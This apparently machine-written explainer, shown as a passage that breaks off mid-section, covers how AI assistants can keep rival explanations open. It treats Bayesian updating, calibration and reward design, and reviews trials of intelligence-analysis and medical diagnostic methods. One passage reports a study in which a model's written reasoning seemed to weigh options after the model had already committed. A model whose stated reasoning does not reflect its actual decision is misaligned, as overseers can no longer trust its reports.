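# Training AI assistants to keep competing hypotheses open

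## What it means to keep several explanations open

People rarely give an AI assistant everything it needs in their first message. Someone may describe a fault or a symptom but mention the deciding detail several messages later, or never. Until then, more than one explanation fits. The assistant can pick the most plausible one and build on it, or it can keep a *hypothesis list* of the explanations it currently considers possible, each with a rough weight. The *leading hypothesis* is the one with the highest weight at a given moment.

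In his 1890 essay *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses*, the geologist T. C. Chamberlin urged investigators to bring up every reasonable explanation at the start and develop them together as a "family of hypotheses". He argued that people with a single theory grow fond of it, then magnify the facts that suit it and neglect the others. Holding the theory provisionally was little protection, he thought, because a working hypothesis "may with the utmost ease degenerate into a ruling theory". Whether or not a language model can grow fond of a theory, its earlier replies are part of the input for each new one, so an early guess feeds into everything that follows.

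### The checkout example

An online shop's checkout fails now and then, and the owner asks an assistant why. The assistant starts by assigning a probability of 0.50 to database contention (many requests competing for the same records), 0.30 to the outside payment processor, and 0.15 to a faulty release (a recent software update with a bug). The remaining 0.05 goes to the *catch-all hypothesis*, "something not yet on the list". Then the owner mentions that only the mobile app has the problem.

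The assistant uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each explanation. This requires a likelihood for each one, which is how probable the new fact would be if that explanation were true. A database that serves both the app and the website would seldom cause trouble in the app alone, so the likelihood for a database fault is low. A faulty release may well have gone only to the app, so the likelihood for that explanation is high. The assistant multiplies each starting probability by its likelihood, then divides each product by the total of the products so that the results add up to 1.

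| Explanation | Starting probability | Likelihood of "only the mobile app" | Product | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database contention | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.050 | 0.23 |
| Payment provider | 0.30 | 0.2 | 0.060 | 0.28 |
| Faulty release | 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.090 | 0.42 |
| Something else | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.015 | 0.07 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.215 | 1.00 |

In symbols, P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E), where H is a hypothesis, E is the evidence, and P(E) is the total probability of the evidence, here 0.215. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) also gives a form for comparing two hypotheses, which is easier to calculate mentally. The new ratio of their probabilities equals the old ratio times the ratio of their likelihoods. The release began at 0.15 and the database at 0.50, a ratio of 0.3. The owner's remark was six times as probable under the release, so the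 new ratio is 0.3 × 6 = 1.8, and the release is now nearly twice as probable as the database. Evidence that is much more probable under one hypothesis than another is called *diagnostic*. If the owner had instead reported that customers were annoyed, which is about equally probable under every hypothesis, the probabilities would have stayed about the same.

One remark has moved the database from the top of the list to third place. If the assistant had settled on the database after the first message and dropped the rest, it would have given the database a probability of 1 and everything else 0. Zero times 0.6 is still zero, so the database would stay at 1, and no later clue could change this, however strong. The assistant could recover only by drawing up a new list, and a model that is sure of its answer has no reason to do so. Statisticians guard against this mistake with Cromwell's rule,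 which reserves probabilities of 0 and 1 for logical falsehoods and truths.

The catch-all protects against a subtler version of the same error, in which the true explanation was never on the list. It should become more probable when every named explanation predicts the evidence badly. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New theory about old evidence*, illustrate this with a food inspector who tests five restaurant dishes for salmonella. She assumes a dish has a 1% chance of infection in a careful kitchen and a 20% chance in a careless one. All five dishes test positive. If her list has only those two explanations, the evidence favours the careless kitchen by 3.2 million to one. Yet even a careless kitchen would produce five infected dishes only about three times in ten thousand, so the inspector sensibly starts to wonder whether her test strips are contaminated.

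When somebody thinks of a new explanation, Wenmackers and Romeijn split the catch-all into the new hypothesis and a smaller catch-all, and leave the ratios among the older entries unchanged. The catch-all means only that the named explanations are all false, so nobody can really work out how probable a given fact would be if it were true. The philosopher Abner Shimony, who discussed the device in 1970, suggested giving it no number. The 0.3 in the table is a guess, and its main use is to keep some probability in reserve for an explanation that turns up later.

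The other likelihoods are also guesses, and they affect the result. If the database's likelihood were 0.2 instead of 0.1, the database would still lead, by 0.38 to 0.34. Even with rough numbers, the probabilities are close, and there isn't enough reason to dismiss any of the three named causes. The arithmetic also assumes that exactly one entry is true, but several causes can act together. Chamberlin's example was the basins of the Great Lakes, which he attributed to a combination of old river valleys, glacial erosion and a sagging crust. Google's *Effective Troubleshooting*, a guide for engineers who keep large computer systems running, notes that failures can also have several joint causes. An assistant can handle such cases by giving the combination its own entry, such as a faulty release that also overloads the database.

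### Closing too early and never closing

*Closure* is the decision to stop investigating and to state or act on one explanation. Designers can set the point of closure in advance. *Uncertainty as a Planning Signal* (2026) describes an assistant that commits once its leading candidate passes a set probability and the probabilities across the whole list are concentrated enough. *Motivated closing of the mind* (Kruglanski and Webster, 1996) describes a need for closure in people that has two tendencies, an urge to settle as soon as possible and an urge to stay settled for as long as possible. The distinction is also useful for assistants, whatever causes the behavior in them. Blaming the database after one message is a different fault from still blaming it after hearing about the mobile app, and a model could have either fault without the other.

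*Premature closure* means settling on an explanation before the available evidence supports it. The term comes from medicine. *Rethinking clinical decision-making to improve clinical reasoning* (Corrao and Argano, 2022) defines it as stopping the diagnostic process before the clinician has gathered or verified all the information. Whether closure was premature depends on the evidence at the time, not on whether the explanation turns out to be right. An assistant that blames the database based only on the first message has closed prematurely, even if the database later proves to be at fault.

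The opposite failure is *hedging*, which means qualifying an answer, or listing alternatives, in a way that does not help the user decide or find out more. An assistant hedges if it gives the shop owner four possible causes and recommends looking into all of them. It could express just as much doubt and still give the owner something to act on by naming the release as the most likely cause and the payment provider as the next, then asking whether customers on the previous version of the app see the same failures. *Abstention* is declining to give an answer because the information does not support one. It can be the right reply, for example if the owner demands the exact line of faulty code but has supplied no code.

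Chamberlin saw that his own method could lead to endless wavering in people used to weighing every small piece of evidence. He thought that steadily following a poorer policy could work better than vacillating between better ones. A late answer is also not necessarily a careful one. *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), a study of models that interpret both images and text, found that models still uncommitted four fifths of the way through a conversation usually could not put the answer together from a transcript full of their own hedges. An assistant that lists possibilities for ten turns fails the shop owner as badly as one that immediately blames the database.

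### Holding alternatives, showing them and delaying action

An assistant can keep several explanations open without mentioning them, and it can act while it is still considering them. Keeping them open therefore doesn't require long, doubtful replies or slow decisions.

Chamberlin noticed that parallel thinking is hard to put into words because language expresses one line of thought at a time. A good assistant will often leave most of its possible explanations unstated. *Composition, Not Conversation* recommends that a model "hold a hypothesis without stating it" and commit when the last piece of supporting evidence arrives. How many explanations to mention depends on the user's needs. Telling the shop owner about the payment provider is useful if a call to the provider could rule it out, but listing remote possibilities would help little.

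A model's written reasoning is also a poor guide to whether it has already settled on an answer. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, had a small OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, navigate a text maze with a key to collect and a locked door to pass. They cut off its reasoning at many points and forced it to choose a move. At the median, the preferred move stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. The researchers could also locate an explicit commitment in the text of 753 decisions, and in nearly all of these the preference had settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). So a passage that appears to weigh options may come from a model that has already settled on one. The result concerns one model in one maze, but it is reason enough not to treat a list of alternatives as proof that the model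 is still considering them.

Choosing what to do is also separate from deciding which explanation is true. Google tells its engineers that in a major outage they should first get the system working as well as it can, for instance by diverting traffic, and preserve the logs so they can look for the cause later. The shop owner can similarly send app customers to the website, which helps whichever explanation is true. *SayWhen* (2026), a method for assistants that begin to speak early, makes this a procedure. The system generates several weighted guesses about how the user will go on, each with a plan of action. It selects guesses from the highest weight down until their combined weight reaches a set share, then commits only to what their plans all have in common.

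When no single action suits all the remaining hypotheses and waiting is dangerous, it can be right to act on the leading one and keep investigating. Newman-Toker (2013), in *From Possible to Probable to Sure to Wrong*, discusses a patient with a brain tumour whose doctors provisionally diagnosed inflamed blood vessels in the brain and treated him for that. Newman-Toker considers the treatment reasonable because the suspected disease carried a risk of stroke. The doctors' mistake was that they gradually came to treat the diagnosis as certain, both in their thinking and in the records, and did not reconsider it when scans contradicted it.

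### When an open list is worth its cost

Keeping several explanations open takes computation and tends to lengthen replies, and each clarifying question uses up some of the user's patience. Keeping them open is worthwhile when the evidence is ambiguous, a mistake would have serious consequences, and the assistant can get more evidence.

Okcu and colleagues use a measure from decision theory that combines the first two conditions, the expected value of perfect information: how much better the decision would be, on average, if one knew the truth before choosing. Suppose that each named cause of the checkout failures has its own repair, that the right repair is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and that nobody has a repair for an unlisted cause. Undoing the release now is worth 0.42 on average. Finding the cause first and then choosing the repair is worth 0.93, the combined probability of the three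 named causes. The difference, 0.51, is the most the owner should pay for further inquiry. An investigation that costs more than that, in lost sales or in engineers' time, is a bad bargain even though the leading hypothesis is more likely wrong than right. (Undoing the release is also a test. If the failures continue, the release was probably innocent.)

By the same measure, keeping the list open is wasted effort when all the live explanations call for the same response. Newman-Toker makes this point about medicine, where settling a diagnosis matters most when it would change the treatment. If a wrong guess would waste only five seconds of the user's time, as with a request for a synonym, the assistant should guess. If no more evidence can be had, it should give its best answer with an honest probability. OpenAI (2025), in a document on how its models should behave, applies a similar test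 to clarifying questions: the assistant should consider which actions are sensitive to its assumptions about what the user wants.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Probabilities on a list of explanations are useful only if they are *calibrated*, meaning that they match how often the explanations turn out to be true. If an assistant gives a probability of 0.42 to each of a hundred explanations, about 42 of them should prove correct. Probabilities can add up to 1 without being calibrated. The weights in *SayWhen*, for example, come from the model's own report, and the paper notes that they are not calibrated. Checking calibration requires a record of many cases with known outcomes. Newman-Toker proposes such a record for doctors, who would grade their certainty in every diagnosis and compare the grades with what happened to the patients.

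The *Brier score* of a stated probability is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which is coded 1 if the statement was true and 0 if it was false. Lower is better. If the release turns out to be at fault, the assistant's 0.42 scores (0.42 − 1)², or about 0.34. The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that a forecaster gets its best expected score by stating the probability it actually believes, without exaggerating or understating its confidence. An assistant that answered every checkout complaint with the same 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 might be perfectly calibrated over a year while ignoring everything the owners told it, but it would get worse Brier scores than one that used those details well.

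### How training shapes an assistant

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. They then turn it into an assistant, usually in two ways. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to imitate example responses. In *reinforcement learning*, it writes its own responses, each gets a numerical score called the *reward*, and training makes high-reward responses more likely. The reward may come from people's judgments, another model, or a program that checks the result, such as the final answer to a sum. Using a program this way is called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR).

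Examples alone may not be enough to teach a model a habit of mind. In work on the ethical conduct of its Claude models, Anthropic found that training on demonstrations of the desired behaviour was often insufficient, and that combining them with teaching about the underlying principles appeared to work best. That work did not test whether the same holds for keeping hypotheses open.

Rewards can push a model to name a cause on weak evidence or to abstain when a guess would be useful. Suppose the reward is 1 for naming the true cause of the checkout failures and 0 for anything else. If there is a 42% chance that the release is the cause, naming it scores 0.42 on average and abstaining scores 0. The model therefore learns to name a cause however weak the evidence, and it gains nothing by adding that it is only 42% sure. If a wrong answer scores −1 instead, naming the release scores 0.42 − 0.58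 = −0.16 on average, so the model does better to abstain, even when the owner would have welcomed a good guess.

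## Borrowing from intelligence analysis: the analysis of competing hypotheses

Intelligence analysts often have evidence that fits several explanations, and their employers have long tried to stop them from settling on one too soon. The best-known method for this is the *analysis of competing hypotheses* (ACH), in which the analyst rates each piece of evidence against every hypothesis in a table. Richards Heuer, a veteran of the US Central Intelligence Agency, invented it. His *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) collects articles he wrote for colleagues there between 1978 and 1986. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) links the spread of such techniques to the intelligence failures before the September 11 attacks and the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A 2004 US law made structured techniques compulsory in intelligence work, and US and British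 government handbooks have since recommended ACH by name.

Trials with people give little reason to teach an AI assistant all of ACH, though the method is an obvious candidate because it already exists as written instructions and a model could fill in the table itself. Some of its steps seem useful, but its scoring rule can produce a wrong answer from good evidence.

### The eight steps

According to the book's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, most analysts pick the answer they suspect is right, check whether the evidence supports it, and stop looking if it does. The trouble is that most of the evidence for a favourite explanation usually fits its rivals too. The chapter recommends eight steps instead:

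1. List the possible hypotheses, preferably with a group of people from different backgrounds. More than seven may be unmanageable.
2. List the important evidence and arguments. Include assumptions, and anything that should have happened under a hypothesis but didn't.
3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, and rate how consistent each item is with each hypothesis.
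4. Refine the matrix. Reword, add or merge hypotheses, and move evidence that doesn't help to tell them apart to a separate list.
5. Draw tentative conclusions, trying to disprove hypotheses rather than prove them.
6. Find the few items that the conclusion depends on most, and ask what would follow if they were wrong or misleading.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, not just the leading one.
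8. Name future events that would be a sign that the conclusion is wrong.

When listing hypotheses, analysts should distinguish unproven ones from disproved ones. An unproven hypothesis merely lacks supporting evidence, and the analyst should keep it until there is evidence against it. Heuer's example is deception by an opponent, which leaves few traces when done well. In the checkout example, a fault at the payment provider is unproven as long as nobody has reported an outage there. Logs showing that every failed order had already been paid for would come close to disproving it.

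The chapter calls the third step perhaps the most important, and the one people are most likely to misunderstand. The analyst takes one item of evidence at a time and works across the row, asking how well it fits each hypothesis. Only in the fifth step does the analyst work down the columns and judge each hypothesis as a whole. The chapter illustrates this with invented evidence about whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993. An analyst who looked only at the "no retaliation" column would have counted Saddam Hussein's public statement that he would not retaliate as support. Working across the row shows that the statement isn't diagnostic, because he might have said the same thing whatever he was planning. More frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents were diagnostic, because they were more likely if Iraq was preparing to strike.

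### Counting only the evidence against

In the version of ACH that researchers have tested most, analysts rate each item of evidence against each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent). They then add up only the negative ratings and rank the hypothesis whose total is closest to zero as the most likely. The reasoning is that anyone can list a lot of evidence consistent with almost any reasonable hypothesis, whereas a single inconsistent item may be enough to reject one.

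In an example from Mandel and colleagues, hypothesis A has ratings of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2 on five items of evidence, and hypothesis B has 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. Only negative ratings count towards the score, so B wins with −1 to A's −2, although A fits four of the five items very well and B has almost nothing in its favour.

How bad this is depends on what the ratings mean. Suppose they stand for likelihoods of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, from most consistent to least. The likelihood of all the evidence together is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 0.066, under A and 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 0.026, under B. If the two hypotheses started out equally probable, A is now two and a half times as probable as B, and the ACH ranking is in the wrong order. But if −2 meant that the evidence was nearly impossible under the hypothesis, with a likelihood of 0.01, the figure for A would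 fall to about 0.007 and B would be more probable. Counting only the minuses therefore works when contrary evidence comes close to ruling a hypothesis out.

Evidence that strong is rare in intelligence work. Mandel and colleagues suspect that the rule comes from misusing Karl Popper's ideas about falsification in science. One black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, but a single contrary report seldom refutes a claim about a particular case, such as the claim that a certain country is building a nuclear weapon.

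Heuer hedged the rule in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, describing the count of minuses as a rough ranking and telling the analyst, "You, not the matrix, must make the decision." He also suggested that analysts could sometimes replace the ratings with the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis were true, which is the likelihood in Bayes' rule. Analysts would get better answers if they entered likelihoods in every cell and multiplied them by sensible starting probabilities instead of counting minuses, though this method would no longer be ACH.

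### The four tribes

Mandel and colleagues tested ACH on a problem with a known answer. They invented a region with four tribes, the Acanda, Bango, Conda and Dengo, and asked analysts which tribe a randomly chosen captive belonged to. The analysts knew each tribe's share of the population (its *base rate*), how common twelve traits were in each tribe, and which of those traits the captive had. The researchers told them to treat this information as accurate.

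For each tribe, the table gives the probability that a member would match each fact about the captive. If the captive lacks a trait, that probability is 1 minus the share of the tribe that has the trait. For example, 90% of the Acanda practise a religion, so the probability that an Acanda does not is 0.10.

| Fact about the captive | Acanda | Bango | Conda | Dengo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
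| Uses social media | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Speaks Zebin | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Employed | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Practises no religion | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Not from a large family | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Not educated to age 16 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Not of high social status | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Speaks Zimban | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
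| No political affiliation | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Wears traditional clothing | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Not fair-skinned | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| All twelve multiplied, in millionths | 9.27 | 4.12 | 8.54 | 3.80 |
| Base rate | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Multiplied by the base rate, in millionths | 0.46 | 0.82 | 2.56 | 1.71 |
| Updated probability | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.31 |

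This calculation, called *naive Bayes*, uses Bayes' rule with the simplifying assumption that, within a tribe, having one trait makes no other trait more or less likely. The captive is most likely a Conda (46%), then a Dengo (31%), a Bango (15%) or an Acanda (8%).

Without the base rates, Acanda would come first at 36%, just ahead of Conda at 33%. Because ACH has no step for base rates, an analyst could weigh all twelve facts perfectly and still choose Acanda, the rarest tribe in the region.

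The scoring rule does no better here. Suppose an analyst rates a likelihood of 0.10 as −2 and one of 0.25 as −1, and gives everything else zero or more. Counting only the negative ratings, every tribe scores −7. Adding the positive ratings, with 1 for a likelihood of 0.75 and 2 for 0.90, leaves Acanda, Conda and Dengo tied at −2 and puts Bango last at −4. ACH's neglect of supporting evidence is therefore only part of the fault, since five grades are too coarse for this problem even when an analyst counts all the evidence.

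### How 50 analysts did

Fifty British intelligence analysts, with an average of 14 months' experience, took part in the trial. Half of them, chosen at random, had half a day of ACH training and then used the method on the tribe task. The others used whatever approach they liked and were trained afterwards. Mandel and colleagues examined the probabilities the analysts gave. Dhami, Belton and Mandel examined the analysts' written working in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (2019).

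| Result | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all twelve items of evidence | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Took account of how diagnostic the evidence was | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked how sensitive the conclusion was to changed assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Used the base rates | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Gave two or more tribes the same rank | 20 of 25 | 3 of 16 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
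| Chose Conda as the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Average error in each probability | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Average total of the four probabilities | 1.77 | 1.54 |

(Some totals are below 25 because the researchers could not judge every analyst's working.)

The ACH group was more thorough but no better at finding the right tribe. About a third of each group correctly chose Conda, compared with the quarter expected from blind guessing. The average gap between an analyst's probability and the naive Bayes answer was slightly larger with ACH, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Neither group did well, given that assigning 25% to each tribe would have produced an average error of about 0.13.

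Part of the problem was that the analysts' probabilities were not *coherent*, meaning that they broke the basic rules of probability. The captive belonged to exactly one tribe, so the four probabilities should have added up to 1, but in both groups they added up to far more. When the analysts judged only whether the captive came from the friendly or the hostile pair of tribes, their two probabilities added up to about 1. Splitting a possibility into parts seems to have made the parts together look more probable than the whole. An assistant that assigns separate probabilities to a longer list of explanations could make the same mistake unless something forces the total to 1.

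The trial tested ACH as newly trained people use it, which was not quite as Heuer described it. Only five of the 25 analysts in the ACH group relied solely on inconsistent evidence, while 19 combined the evidence for and against. Only one applied the rating scale consistently. Of the analysts without training, 14 drew a matrix like Heuer's on their own. The trial therefore partly compared two groups with similar tables, one of which had also learned a scoring procedure.

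ACH did help analysts judge which facts were useful for identifying the tribe. Mandel and colleagues compared analysts' usefulness ratings with a statistical measure of how much each fact improved the chance of a correct guess. The average correlation was 0.68 with ACH and 0.17 without. But analysts who rated usefulness better were hardly any more accurate about the tribes if they used ACH, whereas in the other group they were more accurate. Apparently, working across the rows taught people which evidence mattered, but the rest of the procedure gave them no good way to use it.

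Mandel and colleagues had more success correcting the answers afterwards. They first replaced each analyst's four probabilities with the closest set that added up to 1. For example, probabilities of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 add up to 1.2, so each falls by 0.05. This reduced the average error across all 50 analysts from 0.23 to 0.15. Averaging the corrected answers then reduced it to 0.09, a total fall of 61%.

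Much of the gain from averaging had little to do with the analysts' knowledge. Averaging pulls extreme answers towards the middle, and it reduced the error of randomly generated numbers by a similar amount. But averaging the analysts' answers also ranked the tribes more accurately, which averaging random numbers did not. So the analysts did know something about the relative probabilities, even if individual mistakes mostly hid it. Adding a second analyst and then a third reliably improved the results, but no single addition after that did.

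### Evidence from other trials

The tribe task is a tidy puzzle that presents all the evidence at once. Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004) used a messier problem in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, a study from the US research organisation MITRE. They sent 24 people 60 items of evidence, in four rounds, about the 1989 explosion on the battleship USS Iowa. The three possible causes were that a crewman had rammed the powder bags too hard, that friction had produced a spark, or that someone had planted a device. The early rounds favoured ramming and sabotage, but by the end the researchers judged that friction had the best support.

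People in both groups tended to give more weight to new evidence for an explanation they already favoured, but they rarely mistook evidence against an explanation for evidence in its favour. Among participants without experience in intelligence analysis, ACH greatly reduced this bias. The correlation between their confidence in an explanation and their rating of the next evidence for it was 0.77 without ACH and 0.19 with it. Among experienced participants, the correlation was already lower without ACH, and using ACH made no reliable difference. Each of these subgroups had only five to seven members, so the result is worth following up but doesn't establish a benefit.

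ACH also did not reliably help people overcome their first impressions. After the last round, both groups still gave ramming the highest average confidence. However, participants may have disagreed with the researchers about how strong the evidence for friction was.

Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, ran a larger test with less tidy evidence. They gave 227 Canadian graduates six graffiti cases and asked whether each suspect was a gang member or a street artist. The evidence came from background checks and from informants of varying reliability. Each participant had first estimated how probable a claim was when it came with a given description or reliability rating. The researchers used these estimates to work out what the participant should have concluded in each case.

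ACH did not improve any measure of coherence. Three of the cases were mirror images of the other three, so a consistent person would have given the same answers with the labels swapped. People's answers to mirrored cases differed by an average of 0.22 with ACH and 0.18 without it, so ACH users were slightly less consistent, but this result was at the edge of statistical significance. People were also too cautious, whichever method they used. Their answers were 13 percentage points from 50% on average, when they should have been 33 points away based on their own numbers.

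ACH users also gave weight to worthless evidence, even with the matrix. A claim that is as likely to be false as true shouldn't favour either hypothesis, but users rated such claims as favouring whichever hypothesis the claim mentioned, with about a third of the effect of perfectly reliable evidence. Karvetski and Mandel also describe an experiment from the same year by Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, in which ACH users tended to count two perfectly correlated facts as if they were independent. An assistant would make this error if it treated a customer's complaint and a colleague's summary of that complaint as two separate reports.

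Whitesmith (2019), as summarised by Karvetski and Mandel, used an intelligence scenario and found that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which evidence appeared. In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, Maegherman, Ask and colleagues (2020) gave 191 law students a case with a main suspect. Some had learned about ACH, and the others had received general information about biases. Each student could ask six questions from a list of 24, with 12 about incriminating information and 12 about exonerating information. Both groups preferred the exonerating questions, so there was no bias against the suspect for ACH to correct. The students also seem to have applied the method badly. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether ACH would help people who do have that bias.

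Researchers have also tested the matrix's layout separately from the rest of the method. They gave 161 staff and students at a British university two hypotheses and twelve items of evidence, with the consistency ratings already filled in. When the hypotheses ran across the top, as in ACH, most people chose the hypothesis favored by counting only supporting evidence. When the rows and columns were swapped, most chose the one favored by counting contrary evidence too. The researchers' explanation involves eye movements and reading habits, so it may not apply to language models.

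The same researchers gave ACH-style tables to 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets. About two thirds weighed evidence on both sides, and nearly all of those changed their answer when the credibility of the evidence changed. Of the nine people who relied only on contrary evidence, as ACH prescribes, just a third changed their answer. Nine people are too few to prove much, but the result does not support Heuer's rule.

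### The case for ACH and van Gelder's objections

ACH has benefits that a test of accuracy would not measure. A matrix leaves a record, so a colleague can see which explanations the analyst considered and challenge a particular rating. The British trial supports the claim that ACH makes people cover more of the evidence and judge its usefulness better. The researchers also largely left the first step, coming up with hypotheses, out of their tests. In the tribe, battleship and graffiti tasks, they supplied the hypotheses themselves. Much of the value of bringing in people with different backgrounds may come from this step, and these trials could not have detected it.

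But the audit trail is useful only if it is accurate. Nine of the 25 analysts in the ACH group reached a conclusion that did not match their own revised matrix, so anyone checking their work would have seen reasoning that had not produced the answer. The maze experiment found a similar gap in a language model's written reasoning.

Defenders of ACH could also reply that real intelligence work differs too much from these puzzles for the results to apply. Dhami and colleagues accept that the tribe task is unusually neat, but they expect ACH to do worse on real problems, where evidence can be ambiguous, unreliable or deliberately misleading. That is plausible, but nobody has shown it. The tribe task depends heavily on unequal base rates, which ACH handles worst, so ACH might do less harm when the starting probabilities are similar.

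The philosopher Tim van Gelder objects to the matrix itself. He argues that it requires too many separate judgments, most of which contribute little. The tribe task needs 48 ratings and the battleship task 180. He also argues that whether evidence is consistent with a hypothesis depends on other assumptions. For example, "only the mobile app fails" counts against a database fault only if the app and the website use the same database. A single cell cannot record that assumption, and if it is wrong, the rating is wrong too.

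Van Gelder also points out that ACH treats hypotheses as a flat list. Some evidence supports a broad explanation, such as "a software fault", without favouring any particular fault, and the matrix has no good place for it. The matrix also can't show arguments about whether an item of evidence is reliable. He says ACH leaves analysts disoriented or confused on problems of realistic size. He proposes hypothesis mapping instead, a relative of argument mapping, and discusses it in posts under *Hypothesis Testing* on his website. His objections are good, but showing that maps lead to more accurate conclusions would take trials like the ones ACH has had.

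### What to copy into a model

The best part of ACH to borrow is checking each piece of evidence against every hypothesis, as the assistant did with the shop owner's remark about the app. The ACH group judged the usefulness of evidence much better, which supports this habit. No trial has shown that the habit alone leads to better conclusions, so the assistant also needs a sound way to combine its judgments.

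Counting minuses is an unsound way to compare hypotheses, so a model should not learn it. The model should use rough likelihoods rather than five grades, start from base rates where it has them, and make the hypotheses' probabilities sum to 1. A short program can do that last step more reliably than a person or a model. If two items of evidence come from the same source, the assistant should count them largely as one. Averaging several separate estimates from the model may also help, but those estimates are likely to share more mistakes than different analysts' answers do, so the 61% improvement found with analysts does not predict how much models would improve.

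The sensitivity check and the list of future signs are easy to copy. The assistant could note that its case against the database depends on the owner's remark about the app, and list the result of undoing the release as a sign to watch for. In the trial, trained analysts were much more likely to make sensitivity checks, but they were no more accurate. These steps are still useful in a conversation, because the assistant can use them to decide what to ask next and when to change its mind.

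A model should also follow Heuer's advice to keep evidence that does not currently distinguish between its hypotheses, in case the list changes. The fact that the checkout failures only happen in the evening may do little to distinguish between the first three explanations, but it becomes important as soon as someone mentions a backup that runs every night at eight.

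## Borrowing from medicine: differential diagnosis and premature closure

Doctors routinely keep a *differential diagnosis*, a ranked list of the conditions that could explain a patient's findings. Researchers can test doctors and medical students on cases with a confirmed diagnosis, so medicine has a good deal of evidence about committing to a diagnosis too early and how to prevent it. The trials suggest that writing down alternatives helps little if people don't know which findings would distinguish them.

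### Building and pruning the list

A differential starts from the patient's complaint. For a 60-year-old with sudden chest pain, a doctor might consider a heart attack, a strained muscle, acid reflux, a blood clot in the lung, and an aortic dissection (a tear in the wall of the body's largest artery). Questions, examinations and tests then make some of these more likely and others less likely. The early list matters because the hypotheses a doctor considers determine which information the doctor collects and how the doctor interprets it (Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues, 2021, *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*). If nothing on the list fits, the doctor may have to go back to the patient. *Clinical Reasoning*, a study of how expert clinicians handle complex cases, quotes one who instinctively suspects a gap in the patient's history when people get the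 answer wrong.

Doctors consider danger as well as probability when they prune the list. An aortic dissection is a much rarer cause of chest pain than a heart attack, but it can kill within hours, and the clot-dissolving drugs that help some heart attack patients can make it worse. *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care; a scoping review* (Awanzo and Thompson, 2025) uses these two conditions to illustrate *anchoring*, in which a clinician relies too heavily on early findings and fails to adjust when later ones conflict with them.

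Some invented numbers show why the dissection stays on the list. Suppose the doctor gives it a probability of 2%, and finding it now would spare the patient 100 units of harm. A scan does 1 unit of harm, counting radiation, delay and expense. On average, the scan would prevent about 0.02 × 100 = 2 units of harm, twice what it causes, so the doctor should order it even though the patient probably has something else. A strained muscle might be 15 times as probable, but missing it for a day does so little harm that it needs no test.

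Suppose the scan detects 98% of dissections and gives a false alarm in 5% of patients without one. A clear result is then about 0.021 times as likely in a patient with a dissection as in a patient without one (0.02 / 0.95), so it reduces the probability of dissection from 2% to about 0.04%. Another scan would be worth at most 0.04 units, so the doctor can stop testing. In this sense, an "excluded" disease is one too improbable to justify another test, given the harm it could do. The doctor can put it back on the list if new symptoms appear.

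*Regret among primary care physicians* offers some support for continuing to consider dangerous conditions. Doctors in this survey reported 29 cases in which the final diagnosis differed from the first, and in 28 of them the final one was at least as serious. However, people asked about regret are more likely to remember serious cases.

The shop owner's assistant could apply the same reasoning to the possibility that the checkout is failing because an intruder has planted code on the payment page to steal card numbers. This is unlikely, but the damage could be severe and an engineer can check the page quickly. The assistant should suggest the check early, even though it considers the faulty release much more probable.

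### The evidence that premature closure is common

Medical authors often describe premature closure as the most common thinking error in diagnosis. They usually cite *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (Graber, Franklin and Gordon, 2005), which examined 100 errors involving internists. The cases came from voluntary reports, hospitals' quality checks, and autopsies that contradicted the diagnosis. Ninety involved injury, including 33 deaths. The researchers read the records and, where possible, interviewed those involved.

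The study found cognitive problems in 74% of the cases and organisational problems, such as poor communication, in 65%. Most errors had several causes, and cases where someone or something was at fault had an average of 5.9 contributing factors. Premature closure was the most common single cause, while faulty or inadequate knowledge was uncommon.

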